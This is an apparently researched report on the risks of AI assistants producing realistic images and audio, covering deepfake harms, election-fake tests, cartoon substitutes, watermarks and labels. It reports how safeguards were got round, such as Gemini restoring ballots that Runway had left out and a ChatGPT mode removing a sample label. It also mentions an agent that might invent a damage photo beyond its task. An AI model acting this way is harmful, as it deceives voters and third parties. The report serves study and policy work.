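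Sexual images can harm the person depicted even if nobody believes they are real. Many viewers of the Grok video of Taylor Swift would have known that it was generated, but it was still a lifelike depiction, made without her consent, of a real woman undressing. A written description could also be abusive, but a realistic video adds to the harm by showing her recognisable face and body to everyone who comes across it.

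### Doubting real recordings

As convincing fakes become common, people have more reason to doubt genuine recordings. Dishonest people can then dismiss a real recording as a deepfake, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report that politicians across the political spectrum can win back support by falsely calling a real scandal fake. The tactic was less believable when there was video of the scandal than when there was only a written report, so as of 2024 people still gave video some extra weight as evidence.

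Some of the best evidence for wider distrust comes from the experiments on voices. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human recordings to two groups of listeners. Those who heard them alongside generic synthetic voices judged 81% of the recordings to be human, but those who heard them alongside voice clones judged only 62% to be human. The clones were more convincing than the generic voices, and the researchers suspect that listeners who heard the clones began to second-guess themselves.

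People also mistake real photographs and film for fakes. Only three images in Microsoft's game were judged correctly by fewer than 20% of players, and all three were real. The one most often misjudged showed American troops in Afghanistan. In the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers accepted real footage of natural scenery as real only 48% of the time. *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment that used only authentic photographs, in which most participants confidently labelled many of the faces as fake. Asking people to look for fakes makes them suspicious, so it is hard to separate the effect of generated media from the effect of the question.

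### The sceptics' case

*Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that fears about generative AI and elections have been exaggerated. Commentators predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon" before the 2024 elections, but it didn't happen.

Part of their explanation is that people's votes are very hard to change by any means. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. If well-funded professional campaigns achieve so little, a fake video is unlikely to achieve much more.

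Simon and Altay argue that the spread of misinformation depends more on demand than on supply. People who consume a lot of it tend to seek it out because it supports what they already think. Crude methods, such as putting a false caption on an old photograph or slowing down a video, are enough to satisfy them. The source also matters more than the quality of the image. In Simon and Altay's example, a poor video from an old smartphone would have much more impact if the BBC shared it than a high-quality video shared by a typical social media user.

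This is a strong argument about propaganda, and it fits the small differences between video and text in persuasion experiments. It is weaker for an assistant that answers ordinary questions. Someone who asks what a particular village looks like has no political identity at stake and will probably believe a plausible picture. They also aren't looking for misinformation, and they have chosen the assistant as their source.

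Simon and Altay concede that the quality of information is crucial in some settings, such as a criminal trial. This concession also fits the faked receipts and accident photographs. They also accept that generated content could have a stronger effect on subjects about which little other information is available. For example, a generated picture of an obscure street may be the only picture of it a reader ever sees, whereas there are millions of photographs of the Eiffel Tower. Google's researchers seem to have had a similar concern when they told their assistant not to generate realistic images of little-known places.

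### After the picture leaves the chat

Suppose someone asks an assistant what their town would look like if the river rose by two metres. A paragraph or a shaded map might be enough, but the assistant returns a realistic image of the high street under water. The user isn't deceived, because their question is directly above the image. They then save the image and send it to a relative without the question, adding only "look at this!"

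The relative doesn't see the question or the assistant's explanation, only what looks like a photograph of a flooded street, and has no particular reason to think a computer made it. Simon and Altay count the importance of the source as a protection against anonymous propaganda, but here the source is someone the relative trusts, which makes the picture more believable. If the relative forwards it to the neighbours, the only person who knows where it came from is no longer part of the conversation.

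The picture may also become harder to recognise as AI-generated as it is shared. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) tested people on images that had been sent over the internet or re-digitised, for example by photographing a screen, and both consistently lowered accuracy. The relative may well be looking at a phone. In Kim and Kim's experiment, people on phones did slightly worse than people on computers, and the decline was much steeper among older participants.

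Xue and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to share each video in a chat with family or friends, and the average answer was a low 2.4 on a seven-point scale. When participants thought a clip was human-made, those whose confidence exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share it. When they thought it was AI-generated, those participants were less willing. These are correlations, and people may have had good reasons to share a video they knew was artificial. But they suggest that people who feel no need to check a generated clip are the most likely to pass it on as real.

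In March 2023, a man generated a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat because, he told BuzzFeed News, he thought it would be funny. Kumar reports that many viewers, including some journalists, took it for a real photograph. The consequences were trivial, but less so in January 2025, when generated images of the Hollywood Sign on fire spread during the California wildfires and the authorities had to reassure residents that it was undamaged. A picture that an assistant made to illustrate a question about the fires could have had the same effect, whatever the user intended.

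### When nobody meant to deceive

Most of the evidence on impersonation doesn't apply to unrequested output. The Biden call and the faked receipts required someone who wanted to mislead a particular audience, and that person would have asked for a realistic fake. The exceptions are accidents, as when GPT-4o copied a tester's voice, and agents that do more than their user asked. An agent filling in an insurance claim might generate a picture to fill an empty box marked "photo of damage". The user would then have submitted false evidence without knowing it.

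The research on persuasion applies only partly here. Most of it concerns political messages designed to persuade, and even there a lifelike format added little. The effect Newman and colleagues found is more relevant because it can occur when the picture is accurate and everyone involved is honest, but a drawing or a longer explanation might produce it too.

Realistic pictures can add to general distrust even when the assistant makes them to be helpful. A convincing generated picture of a flooded street gives people a reason to doubt the next real one. One such picture has almost no effect, but a default setting in a product with hundreds of millions of users could have a noticeable one. Nobody has measured how much innocent pictures contribute compared with deliberate fakes.

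The most directly relevant harm is that people mistake generated media for real. Experiments on recognising such media test what people can see and hear, so the results also apply to pictures made with no intent to deceive, which look just as real as those meant to mislead. The risk is lower for the user, who knows they are dealing with an AI, than for people who come across the output later or never chose to use an assistant. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table in a generic synthetic voice isn't impersonating anyone. But listeners took such voices for human about 40% of the time even when they knew some would be artificial, and the person who answers has had no such warning.

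## Is a drawing or plain text safer than a realistic image?

Few people would mistake a cartoon of a flooded high street for a photograph, so drawing the flood avoids the best-documented harm of realistic media. But a drawing can do harm in other ways, and someone may later turn it into a realistic image. A text answer can also get the facts wrong.

Much of the recent evidence comes from American elections. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026, then tested the image generators again in October, shortly before the midterm elections. Its researchers explicitly asked for deceptive media, so their results can't show how often an assistant would produce it unasked. However, some tools offered a milder substitute, and in a few cases the researchers tested how well it worked as a safeguard.

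### Text answers and fake pictures

The study described in Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) began with text. The researchers drew on the biographies and social media feeds of people who deny election results, and put false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens to six chatbots. All six declined to endorse the claims, even when the researchers pressed them.

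Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, had expected the chatbots to give in because they tend to flatter and agree with people. He said in an interview that they often praised the user's patriotism and then presented facts that contradicted the theory (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*).

The chatbots were less reliable on details. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three contained a factual error. For example, the researchers asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker. Claude rightly rejected the idea, but said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

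The researchers then asked for deceptive images, video and audio, and every tool they tested produced convincing fakes. These included a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive.

The two parts of the study set different tasks, so this contrast may not show that text is safer. The researchers asked the chatbots whether a claim was true, and asked the image tools to make evidence for it. Text models can also produce false material on request. Ahmed describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to write news stories under the names of seven invented reporters, which were convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish. According to Norden, all the major chatbots also gave his team advice on making fake content convincing, though most refused to write a large batch of prompts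 for image tools.

Text has a clearer advantage when the subject is an event that didn't happen. An assistant can write that nobody raided the registration drive, but a picture of the raid can only show it happening. Anyone who sees a drawing or photograph of the raid without the sentence misses the denial.

Norden also said that the tools often added things the researchers hadn't asked for, such as government seals and real officials, which made the fakes more convincing. This finding is the most relevant to unrequested generation because it could also affect honest users. For example, a teacher who wants a sample election notice for a civics lesson might get one with a real agency's seal.

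### From refusals to cartoons

OpenAI used to rely more on refusal. Michigan Public (2024) reported in August 2024 that ChatGPT wouldn't generate an image of someone stuffing a ballot drop box. OpenAI said ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the main parties' candidates in the month before the 2024 election (Greene et al., 2025). By the spring of 2026, ChatGPT was occasionally producing realistic election fakes for the Brennan Center. When the researchers repeated their prompts in October, it consistently produced cartoons in response to those about election fraud.

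OpenAI had announced the change that month. Pearl reports in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete* (2026) that the company said images containing election interference, or anything meant to discourage voting, would come out "cartoonified". It wanted to make people less likely to mistake an imagined scene for "documentary evidence", while still allowing illustration and social commentary. OpenAI called the measure a "layer of friction", but Pearl thought it didn't add much friction.

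The October tests covered six image generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, report real safety improvements at only one company. Two of the other tools had made convincing fakes easier to create, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), and the rest had changed little. Gemini's pictures were more realistic than in the spring and had only an invisible watermark, where before they also had a visible one. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled.

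ChatGPT's cartoons show that a widely used assistant can consistently replace photographs with drawings, at least on one subject. But the rule, which is about election interference and discouraging voters, may leave out a lot, including smears against candidates. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested such smears. Its *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced images carrying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. That figure measures what the images claimed, and a false claim about a candidate can do damage in a cartoon too.

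The Brennan Center's tests also don't establish that people believe cartoons less, because they measured what the tools produced and didn't show the results to voters. In an earlier set of tests, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, assumed that realism was the problem. It counted a "safety failure" only when a tool produced an image that was both realistic and misleading, so a cartoon never counted as a failure, however false its message.

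AI images from the 2024 campaign don't show whether drawings are safer either. Fortune (2024) described many of them as cartoonish and absurd, such as one of Donald Trump riding a cat while holding an assault rifle. But a lifelike video of the same scene would be just as hard to believe, so the absurd content may have protected viewers more than the cartoonish style did. A better test would be to show a plausible false scene to one group as a photograph and to another as a drawing, and then ask both groups whether it had happened.

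### Undoing a substitution

Some tools produced most of what the researchers requested but quietly left out the incriminating detail. When they requested a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway, an image and video generator, showed ordinary mail instead of ballots. The researchers then gave the picture to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, which it did. Ahmed concludes that this kind of substitution "is not much of a barrier" and that an outright refusal may sometimes be better.

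A label could also be removed. In the first round of tests, the slower version of ChatGPT, which works through a request before responding, declined to produce a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security. It instead offered a copy marked as a fictional sample and refused to remove the mark. According to Norden, it also suggested renaming the agency the "Department of Hypothetical Security". The faster version of ChatGPT removed the mark and restored the real name on request.

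Companies often reserve their slower modes for paying customers, so most people may well be using the version with the weaker safeguard. OpenAI had fixed this problem by October, when the fast version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slow one refused the request.

Neither case involved turning a drawing into a photograph, but a user can ask for a realistic version, as in OpenAI's cat and otter example. A written description is just as easy to convert, because anyone can paste it into an image generator. The generator's safeguards may prevent this, but Gemini's edit of the Runway picture shows that one company's precautions don't limit what another company's tool will produce.

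This is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop someone who wants a fake. It matters much less when an assistant is choosing a format for someone who didn't specify one. A user who is satisfied with a drawing of a flood has no reason to convert it, and if they ask for a lifelike version instead, they have made an explicit request.

Well-meaning people who receive the drawing later still pose some risk. The American Prospect (2026) describes activists sharing pictures of masked immigration officers whom AI had "unmasked", even though AI tools tend to invent facial features. Some of those activists may have believed these were the officers' real faces. Someone with similarly good intentions could "enhance" an assistant's sketch and end up with a convincing picture of the wrong person, or of someone who doesn't exist.

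### What each alternative leaves

An assistant that avoids an unrequested realistic image has several other ways to answer, and each of them leaves some risk.

| Alternative | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | An invented scene that looks like a recording | False statements |
| Diagram | The same, along with most invented scenery | Wrong labels, quantities or boundaries |
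| Drawing | Confusion with a photograph | False accusations and invented details |
| Labelled realistic sample | Confusion among people who see the label | A realistic fake once the label is gone |
| Genuine photograph with a credit | Invented details | A false caption, the wrong subject or later alteration |

Plain text alone can badly mislead people. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 voter guides written by leading chatbots, which got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. A wrong election date can send a voter to the polls on the wrong day whether it appears in a sentence or on a poster.

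Text can also spread a falsehood that began as a realistic fake. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video, probably AI-generated, that accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Someone who never saw the video could have read its claims in an answer from an assistant they trusted.

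These errors weaken the case for leaving out a picture less than they might seem to, because an unrequested image usually accompanies a written answer, and the user would read the same mistakes either way. Text is also easier to correct at the source. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found chatbots making false statements about a fake picture involving the airline Ryanair and a video with a misleading caption. The chatbots all gave correct answers after Full Fact published its findings. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested its model through its developer interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT experience.

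Diagrams carry a risk that realistic pictures mostly don't, because people use them to make decisions. A shaded flood map doesn't have to invent stranded cars or frightened residents, but its neat edges can look more precise than the assistant's information is. A homeowner might decide against insurance because their house lies just outside the shading. A lifelike picture of the flooded high street would be less likely to lead them to that decision.

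A drawing prevents people from mistaking an invented scene for a recording, but they may still believe the scene took place. People reasonably accept courtroom sketches as records of real trials, even though the sketches don't look like photographs. So an assistant's drawing of a historical event could mislead people if the assistant made up who was there.

Drawings can also harm the people they depict. A cartoon of a named election official burning ballots is not evidence of a crime, but it is still an accusation. Norden said that around 30% of election officials consistently report in Brennan Center surveys that they have faced threats, abuse or harassment because of their work. If an assistant added a real official to a picture unasked, as some of the tools did, using a cartoon style would make the picture less convincing but wouldn't remove the accusation. Leaving out the official would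 reduce that risk more than changing the style would.

A labelled sample suits a user who needs something that looks authentic, such as a trainer preparing a lesson on forged letters. The label protects other people only while it stays on the image. In a separate test of Google's Nano Banana Pro, NewsGuard found that people could easily crop out the visible watermark in the bottom left corner. A made-up agency name in the letterhead is harder to crop out, but an editing tool can change it, as the faster ChatGPT did.

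A genuine photograph contains nothing invented, so it is the natural choice when someone asks what a real place or person looks like. But it can still mislead. In Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026), the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta distinguishes images that are "real" from images that are "true". A photograph of a fire in the Amazon is real, but it isn't true if the caption places the fire in Los Angeles. An assistant that picks a photograph from search results could easily make this mistake by accident.

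People can also alter a real photograph after the assistant has supplied it. The American Prospect reports that in January 2026 a White House account posted an altered photograph of a Black protester in Minnesota that darkened her skin and showed her in tears. Someone who wants to do this could start from a photograph of an identifiable person, but not from a diagram.

The assistant may also fail to find a genuine photograph. Tuquero traced a supposed picture of ballot stuffing to AI after people had passed it off as real (*This image of blue-haired ‘California voter’ is AI-generated*, 2026). A search might return that picture, and chatbots are poor at recognising generated images (Ahmed, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, 2026). Norden's team saw chatbots credit fakes to real photographers. A credit is therefore useful only if it comes from the page where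 the assistant found the picture and includes a link the user can check.

Sometimes no photograph exists of what the user wants to see. If the river has never flooded the user's high street to a depth of two metres, for example, nobody has photographed that. The assistant could show a photograph of a flood in another town to illustrate what two metres of water looks like, provided it named the town, and use a map for the user's own streets.

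## Do watermarks and provenance records make realistic output safe to produce?

If every generated picture carried a permanent mark that every viewer noticed and took into account, an assistant could use realistic images much more freely. A relative who received the picture of the flooded high street would know at once that a computer had made it. People would no longer mistake an assistant's illustrations for photographs, which is the main risk when nobody meant to deceive. Some harm would remain, because a sexual deepfake is abusive even when everyone knows it is fake.

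A watermark or provenance record works only if the company adds it and it survives copying and sharing. A program must then check for it and show the result to the viewer, who must trust the picture less because of it. The technology for the early steps is now good, and most failures come in the later ones.

### Visible labels

The simplest mark is a logo or a phrase such as "AI-generated" on the picture. Anyone can read it without special software, but people can crop it out, and many users don't want it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used image generators and found visible marks in the output of only nine. Five of those nine let users remove the mark with a checkbox or by paying for a subscription.

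OpenAI tells users who want a visible mark to ask for one in the prompt. Leaving the mark off by default makes sense for someone making a party invitation, but less sense for a picture nobody requested, because the user had no plans for it that a small label would spoil.

### Provenance records

A C2PA record is a block of information stored in the image file alongside the pixels. C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind the standard. When ChatGPT produces a picture, OpenAI's software writes a record that can include the tool that made it, the date and any later edits. The record also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the image data, which would come out differently if anyone changed the picture. OpenAI then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key.

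To check the picture, a viewer opens it in a program that can read C2PA records. The program recalculates the hash, verifies the signature with OpenAI's public key, and checks whether OpenAI is on a list of trusted signers. If someone has altered the picture or the record since OpenAI signed it, the check fails.

A successful check of a C2PA record shows who issued it and that nobody has tampered with it. The check doesn't show that the scene is real, or even that a computer made the picture, because camera manufacturers and news organisations use C2PA for genuine photographs too. The viewer has to read the record for any information about how the picture was made.

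The record's main weakness is that it isn't part of the picture. A screenshot copies the picture into a new file without the record. Rijsbosch and colleagues say social media platforms often strip such information from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) adds that resizing a picture or changing its file format can also break the record. So a picture without a record may still be AI-generated.

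### Hidden watermarks

A hidden watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to an image's pixels, so it stays with the image wherever it is shared. The best-documented example is Google's SynthID, which OpenAI added to its own images in May 2026. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had already used it on more than ten billion images and video frames.

SynthID consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and changes it slightly, and the decoder examines a picture and estimates whether the encoder has changed it. Google's researchers trained them on pictures that they had altered in everyday ways, for example by cropping or compressing them. Training looks for an encoder f and a decoder g that minimise the average of

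ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is an image, τ is a random alteration such as a crop, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing the watermark in a marked image, and the second penalises it for reporting a watermark in an unmarked one. The final condition limits how different the marked image may look from the original. Relaxing that limit would make the watermark easier for the decoder to detect but more visible to people.

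The encoder can also hide a short message in the pattern. In the version Google offers to partners, this message can be 136 bits long, more than enough to identify the company whose model made the picture.

### Missed marks and false alarms

The decoder gives each picture a score, and its operators choose the threshold above which a picture counts as watermarked. A low threshold catches nearly every marked picture but also flags some unmarked ones. Raising it reduces these false alarms but misses more marked pictures.

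Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of alteration, including rotations, filters and added text. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of unmarked pictures would cause a false alarm. The decoder then found 99.98% of the watermarks when the strength of each alteration was random and 99.72% when every alteration was at its strongest. The best of the other methods they tested found about 91% and 83% under the same two conditions.

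Even a false alarm rate this low can matter on a large platform, because most pictures there may be unmarked. The table applies the 99.98% and 0.1% figures to a million pictures.

| Share of pictures with the watermark | Watermarks found | Watermarks missed | False alarms | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,980 | 20 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9,998 | 2 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 0 or 1 | 999 | 50% |

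Suppose the platform in the middle row chose a stricter threshold that cut false alarms to 0.01% of unmarked pictures but found only 99% of the watermarks. It would wrongly flag 99 pictures instead of 990 and miss 100 generated ones instead of 2. The 99% is invented, and the real loss might well be smaller. A platform can also reduce both kinds of error by leaving pictures with borderline scores unclassified.

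These results concern everyday alterations, but people can also deliberately try to remove a watermark or forge one on a genuine photograph. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make such attacks difficult and expensive. But a user who forwards an unrequested picture of a flood isn't trying to hide where it came from, so the watermark only has to survive everyday alterations, which SynthID does very well.

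The researchers also found that some simple pictures, such as sparse drawings, pixel art and logos with few colours, are hard to mark without visible damage. One remedy they suggest is to leave nearly uniform images unmarked. This matters little for realistic output, because nobody would mistake most of these pictures for photographs.

### Marks in speech

OpenAI extended SynthID to its generated audio in July 2026. Listeners can't hear the watermark. Like the version for images, it is part of the content, so it can survive some edits. OpenAI lists C2PA records for images but not for audio, and warns that its checking tool may find no signal if a clip is too short or someone has changed it significantly.

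An audio watermark is useful when someone has a recording and time to check it. For example, a voter who receives a suspicious voice message could upload it to the tool, which would confirm the origin if the voice came from OpenAI. The watermark does very little for a restaurant worker who answers a call from an AI agent, because the worker has no file to upload and hears the voice for perhaps a minute. The worker can't hear the watermark, but would know the caller is an AI if the agent said so at the start of the call.

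### From the chat to a social platform

Suppose ChatGPT adds a realistic picture of the flooded high street to an answer, and the user sends it to a relative, who posts it. OpenAI puts a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark on the picture, but no visible label.

| What happens to the picture | C2PA record | SynthID watermark | What people can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| It appears in the chat | Present | Present | The conversation around it |
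| The user downloads it | Normally survives | Survives | No label |
| The user takes a screenshot instead | Lost | Very likely survives | No label |
| The relative receives it in a messaging app | Survives only if the app preserves it | Very likely survives | Whatever the user wrote with it |
| The relative posts it on a social platform | The platform may read it, remove it or both | Very likely survives | A label, if the platform adds one |

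The provenance record is more detailed but easy to lose, so the durable watermark is a useful backup even though it holds very little information. By the time the picture reaches the neighbours, it probably still contains proof that OpenAI's tools made it, but they can't see that proof unless the platform displays it or they check for themselves.

Checking takes some effort. OpenAI has a public page where anyone can upload an image, audio file or PDF to check it for OpenAI's marks. A neighbour would have to suspect that the picture was generated and guess that OpenAI made it, since the page isn't designed to detect other companies' output. If the page finds nothing, they learn very little, because the picture could be genuine, come from another company or have lost its marks.

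Professional fact-checkers are more likely to look for a watermark. Full Fact's *Fact checks election candidate's AI videos and clips of Muslims praying* reports that the charity's tools detected a SynthID watermark in the candidate's videos. The videos showed buses blending into each other and shops with gibberish signs, so a careful viewer could have become suspicious without tools.

### How often platforms add a label

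Several large platforms have promised to read the marks in uploaded files and label the content for viewers. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, from Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, tested that promise in March 2026. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the most, at 67% of the content. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

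Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's earlier audit, in October 2025. In that audit, Indicator published 516 posts with generated content on the same platforms, which correctly labelled only 169 (33%). Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools.

Whether a platform labels an AI picture depends heavily on which assistant made it. In *AI disclosure on social media*, its summary of the March audit, the news-industry standards body IPTC reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some of Meta AI's pictures that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube all missed. Meta marked them with an older kind of metadata, and Indicator found no sign that Meta was adding C2PA records to pictures from meta.ai, even though it sits on the steering committee of the group behind C2PA.

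The perfect score for OpenAI's content is encouraging, but it may not extend to the relative's post. OpenAI hadn't yet added SynthID to its images in March, so the platforms were presumably relying on files that still had their C2PA records. A screenshot forwarded through a messaging app would have had no such record. Platforms that also check for SynthID should do better with such screenshots.

Smaller companies are less likely to mark their pictures. In their 2025 audit of 50 generators, Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks in the output of 19. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models used such marks, but few of the apps built on other companies' models did. Metadata was the most common kind. Twelve generators used it, but only five of those followed the C2PA standard. The EU and California have since introduced laws that require marking, so the figures are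 probably higher now. Most people who receive a picture they didn't ask for are probably using one of the large assistants anyway.

Public detectors are worse. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS surveyed 13 companies (*AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Seven appeared to have no public detector, and only one of the others had a tool that recognised all the images made with its own generator. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a paper mainly about marks in text, points out that EU law requires neither a shared test for marks nor an independent audit, so a company may comply by using a mark that outsiders can't evaluate.

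### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Someone who doubts a picture may well ask a chatbot about it, since that is easier than finding the right company's detector. In the Brennan Center's study of election fakes, researchers generated fakes and then asked chatbots whether they were authentic. Ahmed reports that most of the chatbots got it wrong, even with pictures they had made.

The Brennan Center repeated this part of the study after California's AI Transparency Act took effect and published the results on October 5, 2026. The law requires companies to add origin data to the images they generate and to offer free detection tools, so the chatbots should have had more evidence to use. They still failed to spot the generated images. Ahmed's explanation is that most of the chatbots "aren't looking for" the labels.

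A chatbot can't recognise its own pictures because the model keeps no memory of making them. It judges an uploaded picture by what it appears to show, much as a person would, and the SynthID watermark is meant to be imperceptible. To find the watermark, the chatbot would need to pass the file to a decoder through a tool call, much as it calls an image generator. This should be fairly easy for a company that already runs both a chatbot and a detector.

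Full Fact found similar problems in an analysis published on August 28, 2026. Its staff asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Full Fact reports that multiple models gave misinformation both before and after it had written about the content. So even a published fact check doesn't guarantee a correct answer, although the chatbots did eventually get the fake Ryanair picture right.

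NewsGuard found in January 2026 that leading chatbots relied heavily on the visible watermark to recognise videos from OpenAI's Sora. Without the watermark, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT (also made by OpenAI) 92.5% and Gemini 78%.

In 2025, a web developer in the Philippines made a picture of a lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal. NDTV's *When AI tries to identify AI* reports that he made it "for fun" with Google's Nano Banana, and that it drew more than a million views. People who doubted the picture asked an AI chatbot about it, but the chatbot failed to identify it as fake, even though the same tool had generated it (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025, for the news agency AFP). The developer was shocked that so many people believed the picture and added "AI generated" to his post. Google puts its SynthID watermark on every Nano Banana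 image, so the picture very probably had one all along.

Chatbots also struggle to verify genuine photographs. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a test in which researchers gave seven chatbots ten pictures by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, and where and when it was taken. According to NDTV, all seven failed to identify the photographs' origins correctly.

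Specialised tools that look for visual signs of AI, instead of a deliberate mark, can mistake authentic images for AI-generated ones. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five of these tools for NewsGuard. The tools made this mistake with 13.33% of authentic images overall, and one did so with 40%. The overall rate is more than a hundred times the false-alarm rate that Google's researchers set for SynthID, although the two tests used different pictures. A deliberate mark is much better evidence than visual signs, provided that the generator added one.

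### Do labels change what people believe?

Suppose the platform does label the relative's post. The most useful evidence on what happens next comes from Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They first ran five focus groups, whose members thought labels would help people avoid deception but were wary of how companies would apply them. They then asked 1,354 people to judge news posts with pictures. The posts included both true and false claims, and both AI-generated and human-made pictures, so the survey could measure the labels' side effects as well as their benefits.

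Labelling AI pictures made people less likely to believe false claims that came with them, which is what lawmakers want. But it also made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures. Perhaps they took the missing label as a sign that the whole post was reliable, although a label gives information only about the picture. The labels also made people more hesitant to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures.

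That last effect matters especially for an assistant that adds pictures unasked. If it answers a question about flood risk correctly and adds a lifelike, labelled picture, anyone who sees the two together may trust the answer less. The assistant could avoid this by leaving the picture out.

Researchers have found a similar pattern with warnings on disputed news. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews this work and reports that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect, and it persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Because platforms miss so much generated content, people will also find some unlabelled fakes more credible.

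The same review describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile reduced their trust in it only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. The experiment used text, but a label on a picture may likewise have more effect in a social media feed, where real and generated pictures appear together, than in a chat where the user expects everything to come from an AI.

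### Influence after a warning

People can accept that a video is fake and still rely on what it shows. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) invented a local official called John Carter and made a deepfake in which he admitted to taking a bribe. They warned 75 Americans that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", then showed it to them. Of the 75, 52 agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In a comparison group of 100 people, who watched a version in which a slot machine drowned out the confession, only 12 concluded from the video that he was guilty.

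The warning still helped. In a second experiment, 86.5% of people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 47.1% of those who saw the warning. In a third experiment, where a deepfake showed a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, the warning reduced the corresponding share from 87.5% to 56%.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. Carter existed only in the experiment, so participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were asked to judge, a possibility Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. But *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested warnings on about 1,000 people with a video of a supposed witness and found a compatible result. The warning had a large effect on whether people thought the video was fake and a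 smaller one on whether they thought its information was reliable.

None of these experiments used helpful illustrations. A neighbour who knows that the picture of the flooded high street is AI-generated might still remember the water reaching the chemist's window and take that as a forecast. This does no harm if the assistant calculated the water level carefully, but if the image model put the water wherever it looked most natural, the neighbour can't tell from an "AI-generated" label which details to ignore.

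The wording of a warning also matters. Clark and Lewandowsky found that a general warning that deepfakes exist made people less sure of Carter's guilt but no more likely to think the video was fake. It had a similar effect on people who watched a genuine recording, so the researchers advise against general warnings altogether. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants were told that at least one of five videos was a deepfake, but only 21.6% picked out the right one and no others, and nearly half selected more than one. A standing notice under a chat window that pictures may be AI-generated is closer to these general warnings than to a label on a particular picture.

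False alarms do harm too. When Clark and Lewandowsky attached the specific warning to the genuine recording of Carter, the share of people who judged him guilty because of the recording fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. The drop was much smaller for the genuine video of the influencer. A platform that wrongly labels 990 photographs could therefore discredit some true reports, though how much would depend on the subject.

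Labels may also change beliefs more than behaviour. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label on an article with a representative sample of British adults. Readers thought the article was less accurate when the label attributed it to AI, but the wider effects were limited. If the same is true of pictures, the relative might believe a labelled picture less but still forward it.

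### What marking can excuse

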